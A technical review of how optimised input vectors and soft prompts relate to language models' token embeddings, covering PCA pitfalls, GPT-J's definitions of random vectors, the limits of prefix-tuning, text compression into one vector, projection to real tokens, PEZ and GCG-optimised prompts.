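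A PCA plot can show how optimised inputs relate to the vocabulary only if it includes real tokens. Radevski and colleagues used PCA to plot only the steering tokens they had trained for Qwen3-14B. In their plot, the tokens for languages, lengths, formats and structures formed tight groups, and the `<and>` vector stood apart from all of them. The evidence for where steering tokens lie relative to real tokens comes from the cosines.

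Some of the grouping probably existed before training. Each instruction vector started at the mean of its instruction's token embeddings, and similar instructions share words. If "Answer in French." and "Answer in Spanish." each had four tokens and shared three, and all the token embeddings were perpendicular and equally long, their starting vectors would have a cosine of 0.75. The `<and>` vector started at zero, away from those means. A plot of the untrained vectors would show how much of the final pattern came from training.

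### When under-trained tokens determine an axis

A group of under-trained tokens can determine a leading component, just as a group of optimised inputs can. In a hypothetical model with GPT-J's radii, suppose 500 unused embeddings have shrunk almost to zero and lie 1.718 from the mean of the others. (GPT-J's own unused tokens have kept the shared component.) The group adds a variance of about 0.029 along the shared direction, about 118 times the average per direction. If the vocabulary is otherwise round, the shared direction becomes the first component, with the unused tokens at one end.

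A random vector of length 2 appears at the same end as the unused tokens only because both have almost no component along the shared direction. The vector is 2.0 away from the unused tokens, farther than the 1.42 between two ordinary tokens.

An optimised input can also appear beside a group of non-Latin tokens without resembling them. The rare Chinese, Thai and Abkhaz tokens that Finke found in gpt-oss meet the conditions for creating a leading component, because they lie far from the mean and are unusually similar to one another. Suppose the mean of such a group is 1.0 from the centroid. An input 2.64 from the centroid needs a cosine of only 0.38 with the group's direction to match the group's position on that component, but it would still be 2.44 from the group's mean. If the second axis doesn't capture this difference, the plot shows the input in the middle of the group.

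Properties unrelated to meaning can shape PCA plots, as two papers show. *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control* (Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam, 2024) plots Llama's last-layer hidden states and identifies one tail of the cloud as padding tokens. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) studies fixed embeddings made from small images of each token's characters. These embeddings cluster by token length because longer tokens fill more of the image. The paper attributes this to PCA, which tends to make the property with the most variance a dominant component.

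A simple check is to mark the under-trained tokens on the plot and refit the PCA without them. If an input no longer appears near them on the new axes, the original closeness came from the choice of axes. Measuring distances in the full space is a more direct test.

### Trained prompts beside Llama's vocabulary

Sedov and colleagues plotted trained prompt vectors in red alongside Llama 3.2 1B's token embeddings in blue. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained 20 vectors to go before questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They drew the vectors' starting points either from an isotropic Gaussian centred on the origin or from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariances as the token embeddings. The second Gaussian therefore matched the embeddings' unequal spread.

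They also varied the learning rate, and found that the trained vectors ended up well outside the token cloud for some combinations of starting distribution and learning rate but not for others. Soft prompts therefore neither always collapse onto existing tokens nor always move into a region of their own.

How far the vectors start from the vocabulary depends heavily on the scale of the isotropic distribution they are drawn from. The paper gives this distribution as $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.02)$, and its notation implies that 0.02 is the variance. A starting vector with 2,048 coordinates would then have a length of about 6.4, compared with about 1.0 for a typical token in this model, so every vector would be far from the vocabulary before training starts. If 0.02 was instead the standard deviation, as in many software libraries, the length would be about 0.9, and each vector would start about as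 far from the centroid as an ordinary token.

The learning rate affected where the vectors appeared on the plots, which isn't surprising given the tenfold difference between the two rates, 0.005 and 0.0005. With Adam, covering the distance between two typical tokens of this model takes about 6 early steps in the same direction at the higher rate and nearly 60 at the lower.

The paper doesn't state which vectors the PCA was fitted to or how much variance the two axes explain. The 20 prompt vectors would have little influence on a joint fit unless they were very distant or the vocabulary's leading components were weak. A visible gap between the red and blue points is informative whichever vectors were used, but overlap is much weaker evidence.

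In another plot, Sedov and colleagues used a comparison set that counted tokens as often as they occurred in samples of web text and SQuAD, instead of counting each vocabulary entry once. This gives common words most of the weight and leaves out unused tokens. If PCA is fitted to such a sample, its axes describe the embeddings the model usually receives, whereas the axes of a vocabulary-wide PCA may describe tokens that almost never appear.

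This plot also showed where the vectors started. Many vectors drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the SQuAD sample began outside the region of the text's tokens, and some remained far away after training. The trained vectors partly kept the shape of the starting distribution. Vectors that started from Xavier initialisation, a standard narrow random distribution, ended in the area where they began. So at least part of the separation came from the starting positions.

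All the starting distributions led to about the same final performance, although the more distant ones took longer to reach the same validation loss. Sedov and colleagues suggested that the model can make full use of prompt vectors wherever they lie. However, a few vectors in the distant set ended near the tokens, and these could account for most of that set's performance. The researchers thought this unlikely because earlier work had found very short prompts insufficient.

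Results from Zhang and colleagues weaken that argument. In a test with a GPT-OSS model on mathematics problems, a prompt of 8 vectors recovered 74% of a separately trained expert model's improvement over the original, and a prompt of 32 vectors recovered 90%. The task and model were different, so a few vectors may not have been enough in Llama. Testing Sedov and colleagues' prompts without the nearby vectors would show how much the distant ones contribute.

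### Controls, gaps and overlaps

The following comparisons would make a PCA plot of optimised inputs much easier to interpret.

| Comparison | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|
| The inputs' starting points, before training | Attributing a gap to optimisation when it was there from the start |
| Random vectors with the same lengths as the inputs | Treating the lack of the tokens' shared component as a special property of optimised inputs |
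| An equal number of random real tokens | Mistaking the effect of fitting PCA to a few points for a separate region |
| Each set centred on its own mean | Confusing a shared offset with a different spread around the mean |
| The share of variance on each plotted axis | Reading too much into an overlap on axes that hold little of the variance |
| Full-space distances to the nearest tokens | Assuming that points close together on the plot are close in the embedding space |

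Starting points are especially useful to know when a search begins at real tokens. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for a model that processes images and text, and the nearest text tokens stayed close to those at the start, so they are weak evidence of what the vectors learned. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* found class labels near trained vectors. These labels are stronger evidence in the runs that began from uniform random numbers, because those starting points contained no words.

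Centring can remove a real difference between the optimised inputs and the vocabulary. Subtracting the vocabulary's centroid from both sets preserves their separation, so a researcher needs this method to see whether the inputs lie apart from real tokens. Subtracting each set's own mean centres both on the same point, and the plot can then show only whether they spread in different directions.

A clear gap on a PCA plot does establish a gap in the embedding space, because projecting vectors onto perpendicular axes can't increase the distance between them. If $\Pi$ is the projection onto the plotted axes, then

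$$\|\Pi(z - x)\| \leq \|z - x\|$$

for any input $z$ and token $x$. Two points that are 2.6 apart on the plot are at least 2.6 apart in the full space, provided that both axes show the original units. This guarantee doesn't extend to t-SNE, another common way of drawing high-dimensional data, which rearranges points to keep close neighbours together and doesn't preserve larger distances.

The gap separates the optimised inputs only from the vectors they were compared with. In the image-and-text model, when an object's name was withheld from the query, the trained vectors ended up closest to image patches showing that object. Image patches enter the model as vectors outside the text vocabulary, so plotting the trained vectors against text tokens alone could make them look unlike anything the model normally receives, even though they resemble image patches.

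Overlap in a two-dimensional plot doesn't guarantee overlap in the full space, because a third axis can separate points that coincide on the first two. A third axis can also change how a gap is interpreted. *A\*-Thought-V2* (2026) plotted hidden states from a model trained to replace some written reasoning steps with compressed "latent" tokens. In two dimensions, the latent tokens formed a compact cluster apart from most of the text, but in three they lay partway along the path of the model's reasoning. The plots covered hidden states from a single mathematics problem, so they illustrate the effect of adding an axis but don't establish a general fact about optimised inputs.

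Even in the full space, an input can lie close to real tokens and still affect the model differently. Zhang and colleagues' trained vectors for GPT-OSS were almost identical in direction to their starting tokens, with a median cosine of 0.999. Yet the untrained prompt closed only 2% of the gap between the original model's output probabilities and the expert's, while the trained prompt closed 86.8%.

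## What does a model do with a vector that is not a token?

In published experiments, random input vectors mostly led to vague answers or had little effect. A single optimised vector, however, could make a model reproduce more than a thousand tokens of text. Such vectors also damaged the model's answers to ordinary questions.

### Normalisation and the residual path

The formula for GPT-J's layer normalisation of a vector $z$ is

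$$\text{LN}(z) = g \odot \frac{z - \bar z}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + b$$

Here $\bar z$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the coordinates of $z$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $g$ and $b$ are the learned gains and shifts. Attention and the feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) both receive the normalised vector, and the layer adds their outputs to the original one:

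$$z' = z + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(z)) + \text{FF}(\text{LN}(z))$$

The first term on the right is the residual path, which carries $z$ forward at its full length.

For a typical GPT-J token of length 2, $v$ is about 0.001, roughly 100 times $\epsilon$, which is 0.00001. Lengthening the vector therefore hardly changes $\text{LN}(z)$, but making it much shorter does, because $v$ falls with the square of the length and $\epsilon$ starts to dominate. Before the gains and shifts are applied, the normalised vector has 70% of its usual length if $z$ has length 0.2, 24% at 0.05 and only 0.5% at 0.001. Extremely short vectors in any direction therefore give attention and the feed-forward network almost the same input, the shift $b$.

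If $z$ is very long, the layers barely change its direction on the residual path. Each layer normalises its input, so its output doesn't grow with the length of $z$. Suppose this output has length 10 and is perpendicular to $z$. Adding it turns a vector of length 2 by 79 degrees, one of length 100 by 6 degrees and one of length 10,000 by 0.06 degrees. Even if all 28 layers added such a vector in the same direction, they would turn the longest one by only 1.6 degrees. Deep layers would therefore receive nearly the same normalised vector as the first layer, whereas in ordinary text they receive hidden states that earlier layers have transformed.

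### Asking GPT-J to define random vectors

In the 2023 post on the geometry of GPT-J's tokens, mwatkins also tested what the model does with vectors that are not tokens. At each of 112 distances from the centroid, mwatkins sampled 100 random vectors, put each one in place of the quoted word in the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", and had GPT-J complete the sentence. After reading the answers, mwatkins compiled lists of keywords for recurring themes and counted matches at each distance.

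The table summarises the answers. Its lengths and angles are calculated from the centroid's distance of 1.718 from the origin, because a random displacement is nearly perpendicular to the centroid's direction.

| Distance from centroid | Length of vector | Angle to centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 0° | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 16° | A person who is a member of a group |
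| 1 | 2.0 | 30° | Group membership, authority, states of being |
| 5 to 10 | 5.3 to 10.1 | 71° to 80° | The widest variety, including small round objects, holes, animals and religious orders |
| Over 500 | Over 500 | Nearly 90° | People united by a common characteristic |

Real tokens also lie about 1.0 from the centroid, at about 30 degrees to it, but GPT-J can usually define them. For " hatred" it gave "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". So the vague answers at that distance come from the vectors' random directions, not from a region of the space with its own meaning.

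A model's definition of a token can also stay almost the same when the token's embedding is moved a considerable distance. mwatkins subtracted multiples of a direction that encodes the first letter H from the embedding of " hatred". Removing the whole component along that direction left the definition almost unchanged, and so did subtracting ten times as much. At 20 times, the definition became circular ("a feeling of hatred"), and at 40 times, it described a person who is not a member of a particular group. Moving the embedding in random directions degraded the definition in the same kind of way.

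### What explains the pattern?

mwatkins described the results as a primitive ontology, a set of basic categories arranged in layers around the centroid, and noted that talk of members and groups brings set theory to mind. The post offered no explanation and invited suggestions. The answers do vary with distance, but neither interpretation holds up well.

Near the centroid, the answers depend largely on the wording of the prompt. With "According to the dictionary, '…' means", about 90% of the answers at distance 0.1 were "'to be' or 'to become'", and none mentioned groups. When the prompt named the Oxford English Dictionary instead, 95% were "'to be' or 'to have'". If the centroid stood for group membership, all three prompts should have produced answers about groups. At distances of about 1.5 and beyond, the prompts gave much more similar answers.

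In a later comment, mwatkins reported that GPT-J gives the definition "A person who is a member of a group" even when the quotation marks contain nothing. This seems to be the model's default answer when the prompt contains no usable word. Always choosing the most probable next word also favours such stock phrases, because each word is likely to follow the ones before it.

Several commenters suggested that layer normalisation makes the definitions vague both very near the centroid and very far from it. mwatkins came to doubt this after the empty-string result, since that prompt involves no unusual vector. But the two explanations are compatible, because the empty string shows the model's default answer, while normalisation with the residual path can explain which vectors trigger it. A vector at the centroid has only the component that all tokens share, so nothing in it identifies a word.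 A vector of length 10,000 has a distinct direction, but the layers can hardly change the vector.

The answers at large distances suggest that a vector's length affects how the model responds. A random vector at distance 100 already makes an angle of 89 degrees with the centroid, so moving it out to 10,000 turns it by only one degree and barely changes what the first layer receives. Yet with the dictionary prompt, the answers were still varied at distance 100, while at 10,000 more than three quarters described a member of some group. The growing residual can explain this change, but the change in direction can't.

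Angles also explain why the layers seem to surround the centroid. All random vectors at a given distance from the centroid make almost the same angle with it, so an effect of angle looks like an effect of distance. Random vectors around the origin are nearly perpendicular to the centroid at any distance, and mwatkins found no coherent layers there. The origin itself gave the default answer, while vectors 0.05 away gave varied ones, which fits the calculation that 24% of the normalised length remains at that distance. The absence of layers around the origin can't extend to very large distances, though, because a vector 10,000 from the origin is also about 10,000 from the centroid.

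Normalisation doesn't explain why the answers feature small yellowish-white objects or royal families, or why they were most varied at distances of 5 to 10. One commenter suggested that vectors at those distances resemble the internal representations of concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "spotted salamander", but nobody in the discussion tested this.

*What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, a follow-up from April 2024, extended the experiments to fifteen other open base models from four families and found many of the same oddly specific answers. An accident of GPT-J's embedding matrix is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Similar training text and the definition prompt could lead models with different geometry to give the same default answers. No one appears to have repeated the experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

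### Soft prompts and the limits of attention

Gradient descent can find vectors with much more specific effects than random sampling does. Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), derived a limit on those effects from the formula for attention. Suppose a free vector $p$ stands before some ordinary text. At position $i$, attention gives the text's position $j$ a weight $A_{ij}$ without the extra vector and $A'_{ij}$ with it. If $s_{ij}$ is the score before the softmax, then

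$$A'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ip}} + \sum_r e^{s_{ir}}} = (1 - \alpha_i)\,A_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that now goes to $p$. Every weight on the text shrinks by the same factor. If one word received twice as much attention as another, it still does, whatever $p$ is. With $t_i$ as the original output of the attention head and $W_V$ as the matrix that computes its values, the new output is

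$$t'_i = \alpha_i\,W_V\,p + (1 - \alpha_i)\,t_i$$

so the vector can only pull each output towards one fixed point, $W_V\,p$. A prompt of $n$ vectors can pull it towards points in a space of at most $n$ dimensions.

For a soft prompt this limit is strict only in the first layer. Petrov and colleagues simplified the second layer by leaving out normalisation, residual paths and feed-forward networks. If $\mu = W_V\,p$ and the matrix $H$ turns two vectors into a score, the new score in that layer is

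$$\big(\alpha_i\mu + (1-\alpha_i)t_i\big)^\top H\,\big(\alpha_j\mu + (1-\alpha_j)t_j\big)$$

This depends on $\mu$ differently at each position $j$, so the vector can change relative attention from the second layer onwards. Petrov and colleagues argued that this change is still more restricted than what fine-tuning the weights could achieve, because $H$ stays fixed.

Prefix-tuning inserts free vectors at every layer and can do anything a soft prompt can, so its limits also apply to soft prompts. In one experiment, a transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix achieved 0%, because the head kept attending to the smallest digits first. A second model had learned four tasks and performed one of them at random. With a prefix trained for a particular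 task, it performed that task with 90 to 98% accuracy.

Prefixes could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of ten vectors made the model sort and then add one, a combination absent from training, with 93% accuracy. A prefix reached only 1% accuracy on a counting task that required a different pattern of attention. In a 4-layer model, a small change to the weights gave 92% accuracy on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values gave 0%. These are toy networks, and Petrov and colleagues left open how far the limits apply to large models, which have many more skills that a prefix could select and combine.

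Free vectors, which need not match any token's embedding, can produce more outputs than tokens can. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which one input vector can select any possible output sequence by storing the whole sequence in its coordinates. Ordinary training would not produce such a network. In the trained model LLaMA-7B, prompting with each of the 32,000 tokens alone gave 24,426 different completions, while an incomplete search over single free vectors found 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

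### Steering a network with vectors outside its alphabet

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, measured the advantage of free vectors in a setting where the best possible prediction is known. They trained small networks on sequences of flips from coins with random biases, then searched for six-element prompts that would prepare a network for a coin with a bias of 0.2. They tried all 64 possible prompts of six real flips. None made the network's predictions optimal, but a prompt of six optimised vectors did.

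After $h$ heads in $n$ coin flips, an ideal predictor with no initial preference gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. With six flips, one head gives 0.25 and no heads gives 0.125, so no six-flip prompt made of real tokens yields 0.2. Six flips are also weak evidence, so the network would keep revising its estimate as new flips arrived. The optimised vectors presumably put the network into a state that would otherwise take many more flips to reach.

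In PCA plots of the transformer's internal states, the soft prompts pushed the states visibly outside the region that real flips produce. The transformer was still stable, and its predictions stayed close to optimal for 200 flips, although the search for the prompts had used sequences of only 50.

Soft prompts could not properly prepare the pretrained networks for a mixture of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, even when lengthened to 25 vectors. Fine-tuning the weights worked. No sequence of flips can prepare an ideal predictor for this mixture if it starts from a uniform range of biases, because flips always concentrate its belief around a single value. This doesn't explain why soft prompts failed, since their vectors don't have to represent any possible sequence of flips.

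A soft prompt made an untrained transformer predict flips of randomly biased coins almost optimally, though its performance fell quickly beyond 50 flips. This seems to conflict with the view that soft prompts only bring out skills learned in training. A likely explanation is that even random attention weights average over earlier positions, so the network's states already reflect the proportion of heads, and the prompt only has to make that information usable. The same method had very little effect on an untrained recurrent network.

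### How soft prompts change hidden states

Written prompts and soft prompts can achieve similar accuracy while affecting different layers. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou et al., 2025) compared written instructions, worked examples and soft prompts for sorting sentences into five emotions. It measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the five groups of hidden states at each layer.

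Worked examples made the sentences' hidden states easier to separate in the early and middle layers, most of all around layer 12. A written instruction had little effect in those layers, and a soft prompt of five vectors left them unchanged. The soft prompt mainly affected later layers, where the model prepares its answer. At the last token, from which the model predicts the label, the soft prompt improved separation more than the instruction did but less than the worked examples. It still produced more accurate answers than the examples. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute this higher accuracy to a better match between the hidden states and the unembedding matrix.

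Each sentence also had a topic and an intent, and a soft prompt for one of the three tasks made the groups for the other two much harder to separate in the late layers. Worked examples had a similar but weaker effect. The study measured how well groups of hidden states separated, so it doesn't show whether soft prompts moved those states outside their usual region.

### A whole text in one vector

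The most demanding use of an optimised vector is to encode a complete text. Earlier work had compressed 1,568 tokens into one input vector for Llama-3.1-8B, counting a token as correct if the model predicted it from the vector and the true preceding tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) showed that a vector can reach 99% accuracy by this measure and still be almost useless for reproducing the text. The errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, so when the model generated the text from the vector alone, it went wrong immediately and almost never recovered.

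Their own method starts with one token and optimises the vector until the model reproduces it. It then adds the next token and continues from the current vector, stopping when the model can no longer reproduce the text perfectly within a fixed number of steps. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens before reaching this limit. The vector reduced the model's total surprisal on the text by about 4,400 bits, or roughly 3 bits per token and 1 bit per coordinate of the vector. The rest of the information came from language patterns the model learned in training.

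The number of tokens a model can reproduce from a vector, its capacity, depends on the model. Qwen3-8B reproduced 119 tokens when cut to its first layer and briefly retrained, 625 with eight layers, and 774 with all its layers. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that capacity always rises with depth and model size, but their figures include exceptions. SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers but only 335 with all 24, and with two layers it outperformed Llama-3.1-8B.

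Tarasov and colleagues tested whether these vectors represent a text in a generally useful way. They optimised a vector for the text of each question in two multiple-choice benchmarks and placed it before that text, so the model also had the original words. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Model | HellaSwag, text alone | HellaSwag, with vector | ARC-Easy, text alone | ARC-Easy, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
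| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |

On MMLU, a broad knowledge test for which the models had to write their answers, the optimised vector reduced accuracy almost to zero, and none of the answers had a valid form. A random vector in the same position barely reduced accuracy, so the damage came from the optimisation, not from the presence of an unfamiliar vector. The optimised vector had been trained only to make the model reproduce the text from its beginning, so it may have kept pushing the model to recite the question instead of answering it.

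The compressed vectors attracted 20 to 60% of the attention in some layers. By Petrov and colleagues' formula, a share of 60% leaves the real text with 40% of its original attention. Tarasov and colleagues tested whether this loss explains the lower scores by blocking attention to the vector in chosen layers. Blocking it in only the first several layers restored Llama's score on HellaSwag, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. Blocking it in the late layers, where the vector attracted the most attention, changed little. They found the same pattern in Pythia and SmolLM2.

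This result places the cause in the early layers, whereas Kirsanov and colleagues found that soft prompts mainly changed the later ones. The experiments measured different things, and a vector can start to influence the model in early layers but affect the separation between categories only in later ones. Encoding an exact text is also a much stricter requirement than selecting a classification task.

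### Leaving the cone as a warning sign

If unfamiliar inputs produce unfamiliar hidden states, those states might reveal when an answer is unreliable. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a version of this idea in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. They note that hidden states often occupy a narrow cone, and hypothesise that questions like those in the training data keep the states inside it, while unfamiliar questions move them away and lead to less reliable answers.

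Xu and colleagues had no direct record of which questions were familiar, so they used correctness as a substitute. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for correctly answered questions to get a "familiar" direction, and those for incorrectly answered questions to get an "unfamiliar" one. Correct answers lay closer to the familiar direction, which they took as confirmation.

That test is close to circular, because it used the same set of answers to compute the directions and to check them. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the means of any two groups of vectors. If we score each vector by its inner product with $m_1 - m_2$, the first group's average score exceeds the second's by

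$$m_1 \cdot (m_1 - m_2) - m_2 \cdot (m_1 - m_2) = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2$$

which is never negative. Xu and colleagues compared angles instead of inner products, but much the same applies. Even a random division of the answers would tend to pass, though by a smaller margin. The test also doesn't show that wrong answers leave the cone, since both directions could lie well inside it.

Better evidence comes from answers kept aside for testing. Xu and colleagues combined the cone angles with two other geometric signals, which measure how much the feed-forward networks contribute to each hidden state and how far the state rotates between layers. They trained a program to estimate from these signals whether an answer is correct. With Gemma-3-4B, it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 71 to 86% of the time across six sets of questions. It beat eight other methods on every set, by 16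 percentage points on TruthfulQA but by only one on CommonsenseQA. Scrambling any one signal reduced performance by a similar amount, so the cone angles helped about as much as the other two signals.

All these questions consisted of real tokens, so the results don't show that the method would detect an optimised vector. Another reason for caution is that in Genewein and colleagues' coin experiment, soft prompts moved a small transformer's internal states outside their usual region, and its predictions became more accurate.

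## Can an optimised input be translated into real tokens, or confined to them?

Replacing each optimised vector with the nearest token usually destroys the input's effect. A search confined to real tokens can find prompts that work, but they are often unreadable and produce hidden states unlike those of ordinary text. Models can describe some soft prompts in words, most accurately when the vectors were trained inside a sentence.

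### Replacing each vector with its nearest token

Suppose an optimised vector $z$ is closest to token $k$, so that $z = x_k + \delta$. Nearest-token projection removes $\delta$ and leaves $x_k$. If the search started at token $k$ and stayed closest to it, $\delta$ is the entire change the search made, so projection returns the starting token. This would happen to most of the vectors in Zhang and colleagues' soft prompts, because they stayed closest to their starting tokens.

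In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) optimised 20 free vectors that, when placed after a question, made a small model answer in German for up to 29 of 30 questions. Akar then projected each vector to its nearest token by cosine similarity, and none of the resulting answers were in German.

A projection that fails as a prompt might still hint at what the vectors do, but the hint can be completely misleading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for five classification tasks in GPT-2 Large and chose in advance which text each prompt should project to. Of their 62 target texts, 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. With $t_i$ as the target token at position $i$, they minimised

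$$L_{\text{total}}(Z) = L(Z) + \frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|z_i - x_{t_i}\|^2$$

The second term is like the penalties that keep vectors near tokens, but it pulls each vector towards one token fixed beforehand. The table gives the results for $\gamma = 0.01$. An overlap of 100% means the projection matched the target text exactly.

| Task | Accuracy, no target text | Accuracy, with target text | Overlap with target text |
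|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

At 94% overlap, usually only one word differed. One prompt worked as well as an unconstrained prompt for rating film reviews, yet it projected exactly to a line of C++ code that limits a number to a range.

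Khashabi and colleagues also tried target texts that correctly described the task. These did no better than the irrelevant ones, and the average relative loss of accuracy was about 1.5% for both. They explain this by pointing out that infinitely many vectors project to the same token, and that a deep network can respond very differently to inputs that are close together. The loss of accuracy on film reviews was 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest, as one would expect if larger networks can make more use of small differences between inputs. There are limits to finding suitable vectors near a given text, though, and with only four vectors the overlap fell below 60%.

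These researchers deliberately trained their prompts to project to the wrong text, and an ordinary soft prompt may well lie near relevant words. But someone who sees only the projection can't tell which kind of prompt produced it.

The same vector can also project to different text depending on whether closeness is measured by distance or by inner product. Glitch tokens near the centroid are the closest tokens by distance to many unrelated vectors. By inner product, which Khashabi and colleagues used, a token exactly at the centroid can never rank first, because its score, $z \cdot c$, is the average of all the tokens' scores.

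### PEZ keeps a free copy and a real one

Projecting after every step, instead of once at the end, would let the search take the vocabulary into account, but the search can stall. A vector that starts on a GPT-J token has to move about 0.71 towards another typical token before that token becomes the nearer one, and an Adam step at a learning rate of 0.001 moves it only 0.064. Each projection then returns the vector to its starting token.

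Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoided this with a method called PEZ, which keeps an unconstrained copy of the prompt alongside one made of real tokens.

1. Start the free copy $Z$ at the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.
2. Project each vector in $Z$ onto its nearest token, giving $Z'$.
3. Run the model on $Z'$ and compute the gradient of the loss there.
4. Apply this gradient to the free copy, $Z \leftarrow Z - \eta\,\nabla L(Z')$.
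5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then project $Z$ a final time and return the tokens.

The model receives only real tokens, while small steps accumulate in the free copy until a vector crosses into another token's region. In the GPT-J example, crossing would take about 11 steps towards the same token. Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from the training of networks whose weights can take only a few values. In their experiments on prompts for images, PEZ worked at learning rates from 0.001 to 100, whereas at low rates two methods that project after every step did hardly better than random prompts.

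Restricting the prompt to real tokens lowers accuracy. GPT-2 Large classified 80.84% of a set of film reviews correctly with no learned prompt, 88.12% with prompts from PEZ and 93.35% with a soft prompt. The PEZ prompts, which consist of real tokens, therefore achieved 58% of the soft prompt's improvement. They can also work in other models, whereas a soft prompt doesn't fit a model whose embeddings have a different number of coordinates. The PEZ prompts found on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT from 58.72% to an average of 71.72%, although results varied a lot across the five prompts (a standard deviation of 7 points).

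Free vectors can also do worse when the search objective differs from the final use. Wen and colleagues optimised eight-token prompts to match a picture according to CLIP, a model that compares text with images, then gave the prompts to the image generator Stable Diffusion. On one set of pictures, the generated images' similarity to the originals was 0.697 with PEZ and 0.408 with free vectors, even though the generator used the same text encoder as CLIP. Optimising the free vectors had apparently improved the CLIP score in ways that didn't help to generate the picture.

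### What optimised text prompts look like

The gradient in PEZ predicts the effect of a very small move, but swapping one GPT-J token for another moves the embedding by about 1.42, so the prediction can be wrong. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used alternative, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements for each position. It then runs the model on a random sample of these one-token swaps and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

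Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a version of GCG to find ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B generate an exact continuation. After they removed the useless tokens from one of the 208 prompts, it was "fecture Phoenix Latinoamous]], effectively", which the model continued with "making it the largest city in Arizona".

Although this prompt looks like gibberish, parts of it are fairly easy to explain. "Effectively" leads naturally into "making it", and replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "Arizona" to "Canada". The last token was nearly always crucial in the other prompts too, and few replacements for it preserved the continuation.

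Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete tokens from 73.2% of the 208 prompts without changing the output, 2.6 tokens on average. These tokens are probably there because the search has to fill ten places, even when fewer would be enough. They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Some were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes, while others were keywords with only a few, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

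Order also mattered, even among the tokens before the last one. Shuffling them almost completely destroyed the continuation, so the prompts are more than loose collections of keywords.

Natural prompts gave similar results on the same tests. More than 99.5% of them contained tokens that could be deleted without changing the continuation, and these tokens made up 61% of the prompt on average. Useless tokens and a decisive last token are therefore not unique to optimised prompts. The share of optimised prompts with deletable tokens ranged from 86% in Pythia-12B to 27% in an instruction-tuned OLMo.

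Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, compared optimised prompts with ordinary text. They used GCG to find prompts that produced roughly the same continuations as a given natural prompt, in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small one of their own trained on children's stories. The optimised prompts consisted largely of nouns and punctuation. In the two models whose training text they could examine, the optimised prompts used tokens that were rarer in that text than those in the natural prompts.

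The optimised prompts also used the vocabulary more evenly. On a scale where 1 means that all tokens appear equally often, those for Pythia-1.4B scored 0.93 and the natural prompts scored 0.80. Melamed and colleagues suggest that under-trained tokens may give the search a stronger signal. A simpler possibility is that most tokens in any vocabulary are rare, so a search over all tokens will pick many rare ones by chance. Comparing the prompts with random draws from GCG's shortlists would help distinguish these explanations.

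To compare hidden states, Melamed and colleagues took the vector at the last token in each layer, picked the few coordinates whose averages differed most between optimised and natural prompts, and trained a linear classifier on them. It separated the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy. Similar classifiers did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from one another or from randomly generated ones. If the random prompts were strings of random tokens, the classifier for optimised prompts was detecting something more specific than disorder.

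The hidden states may differ partly because the two prompts often end in different tokens. The prompts also didn't produce identical outputs, which may explain some of the difference. The study kept prompts with a KL divergence of up to 10, at which a continuation typical of the natural prompt is about 22,000 times less probable under the optimised one (assuming natural logarithms).

Setting the distinctive coordinates to zero generally disturbed the model's next-token predictions about as much for natural prompts as for optimised ones, so the model did not use these coordinates only for optimised prompts.

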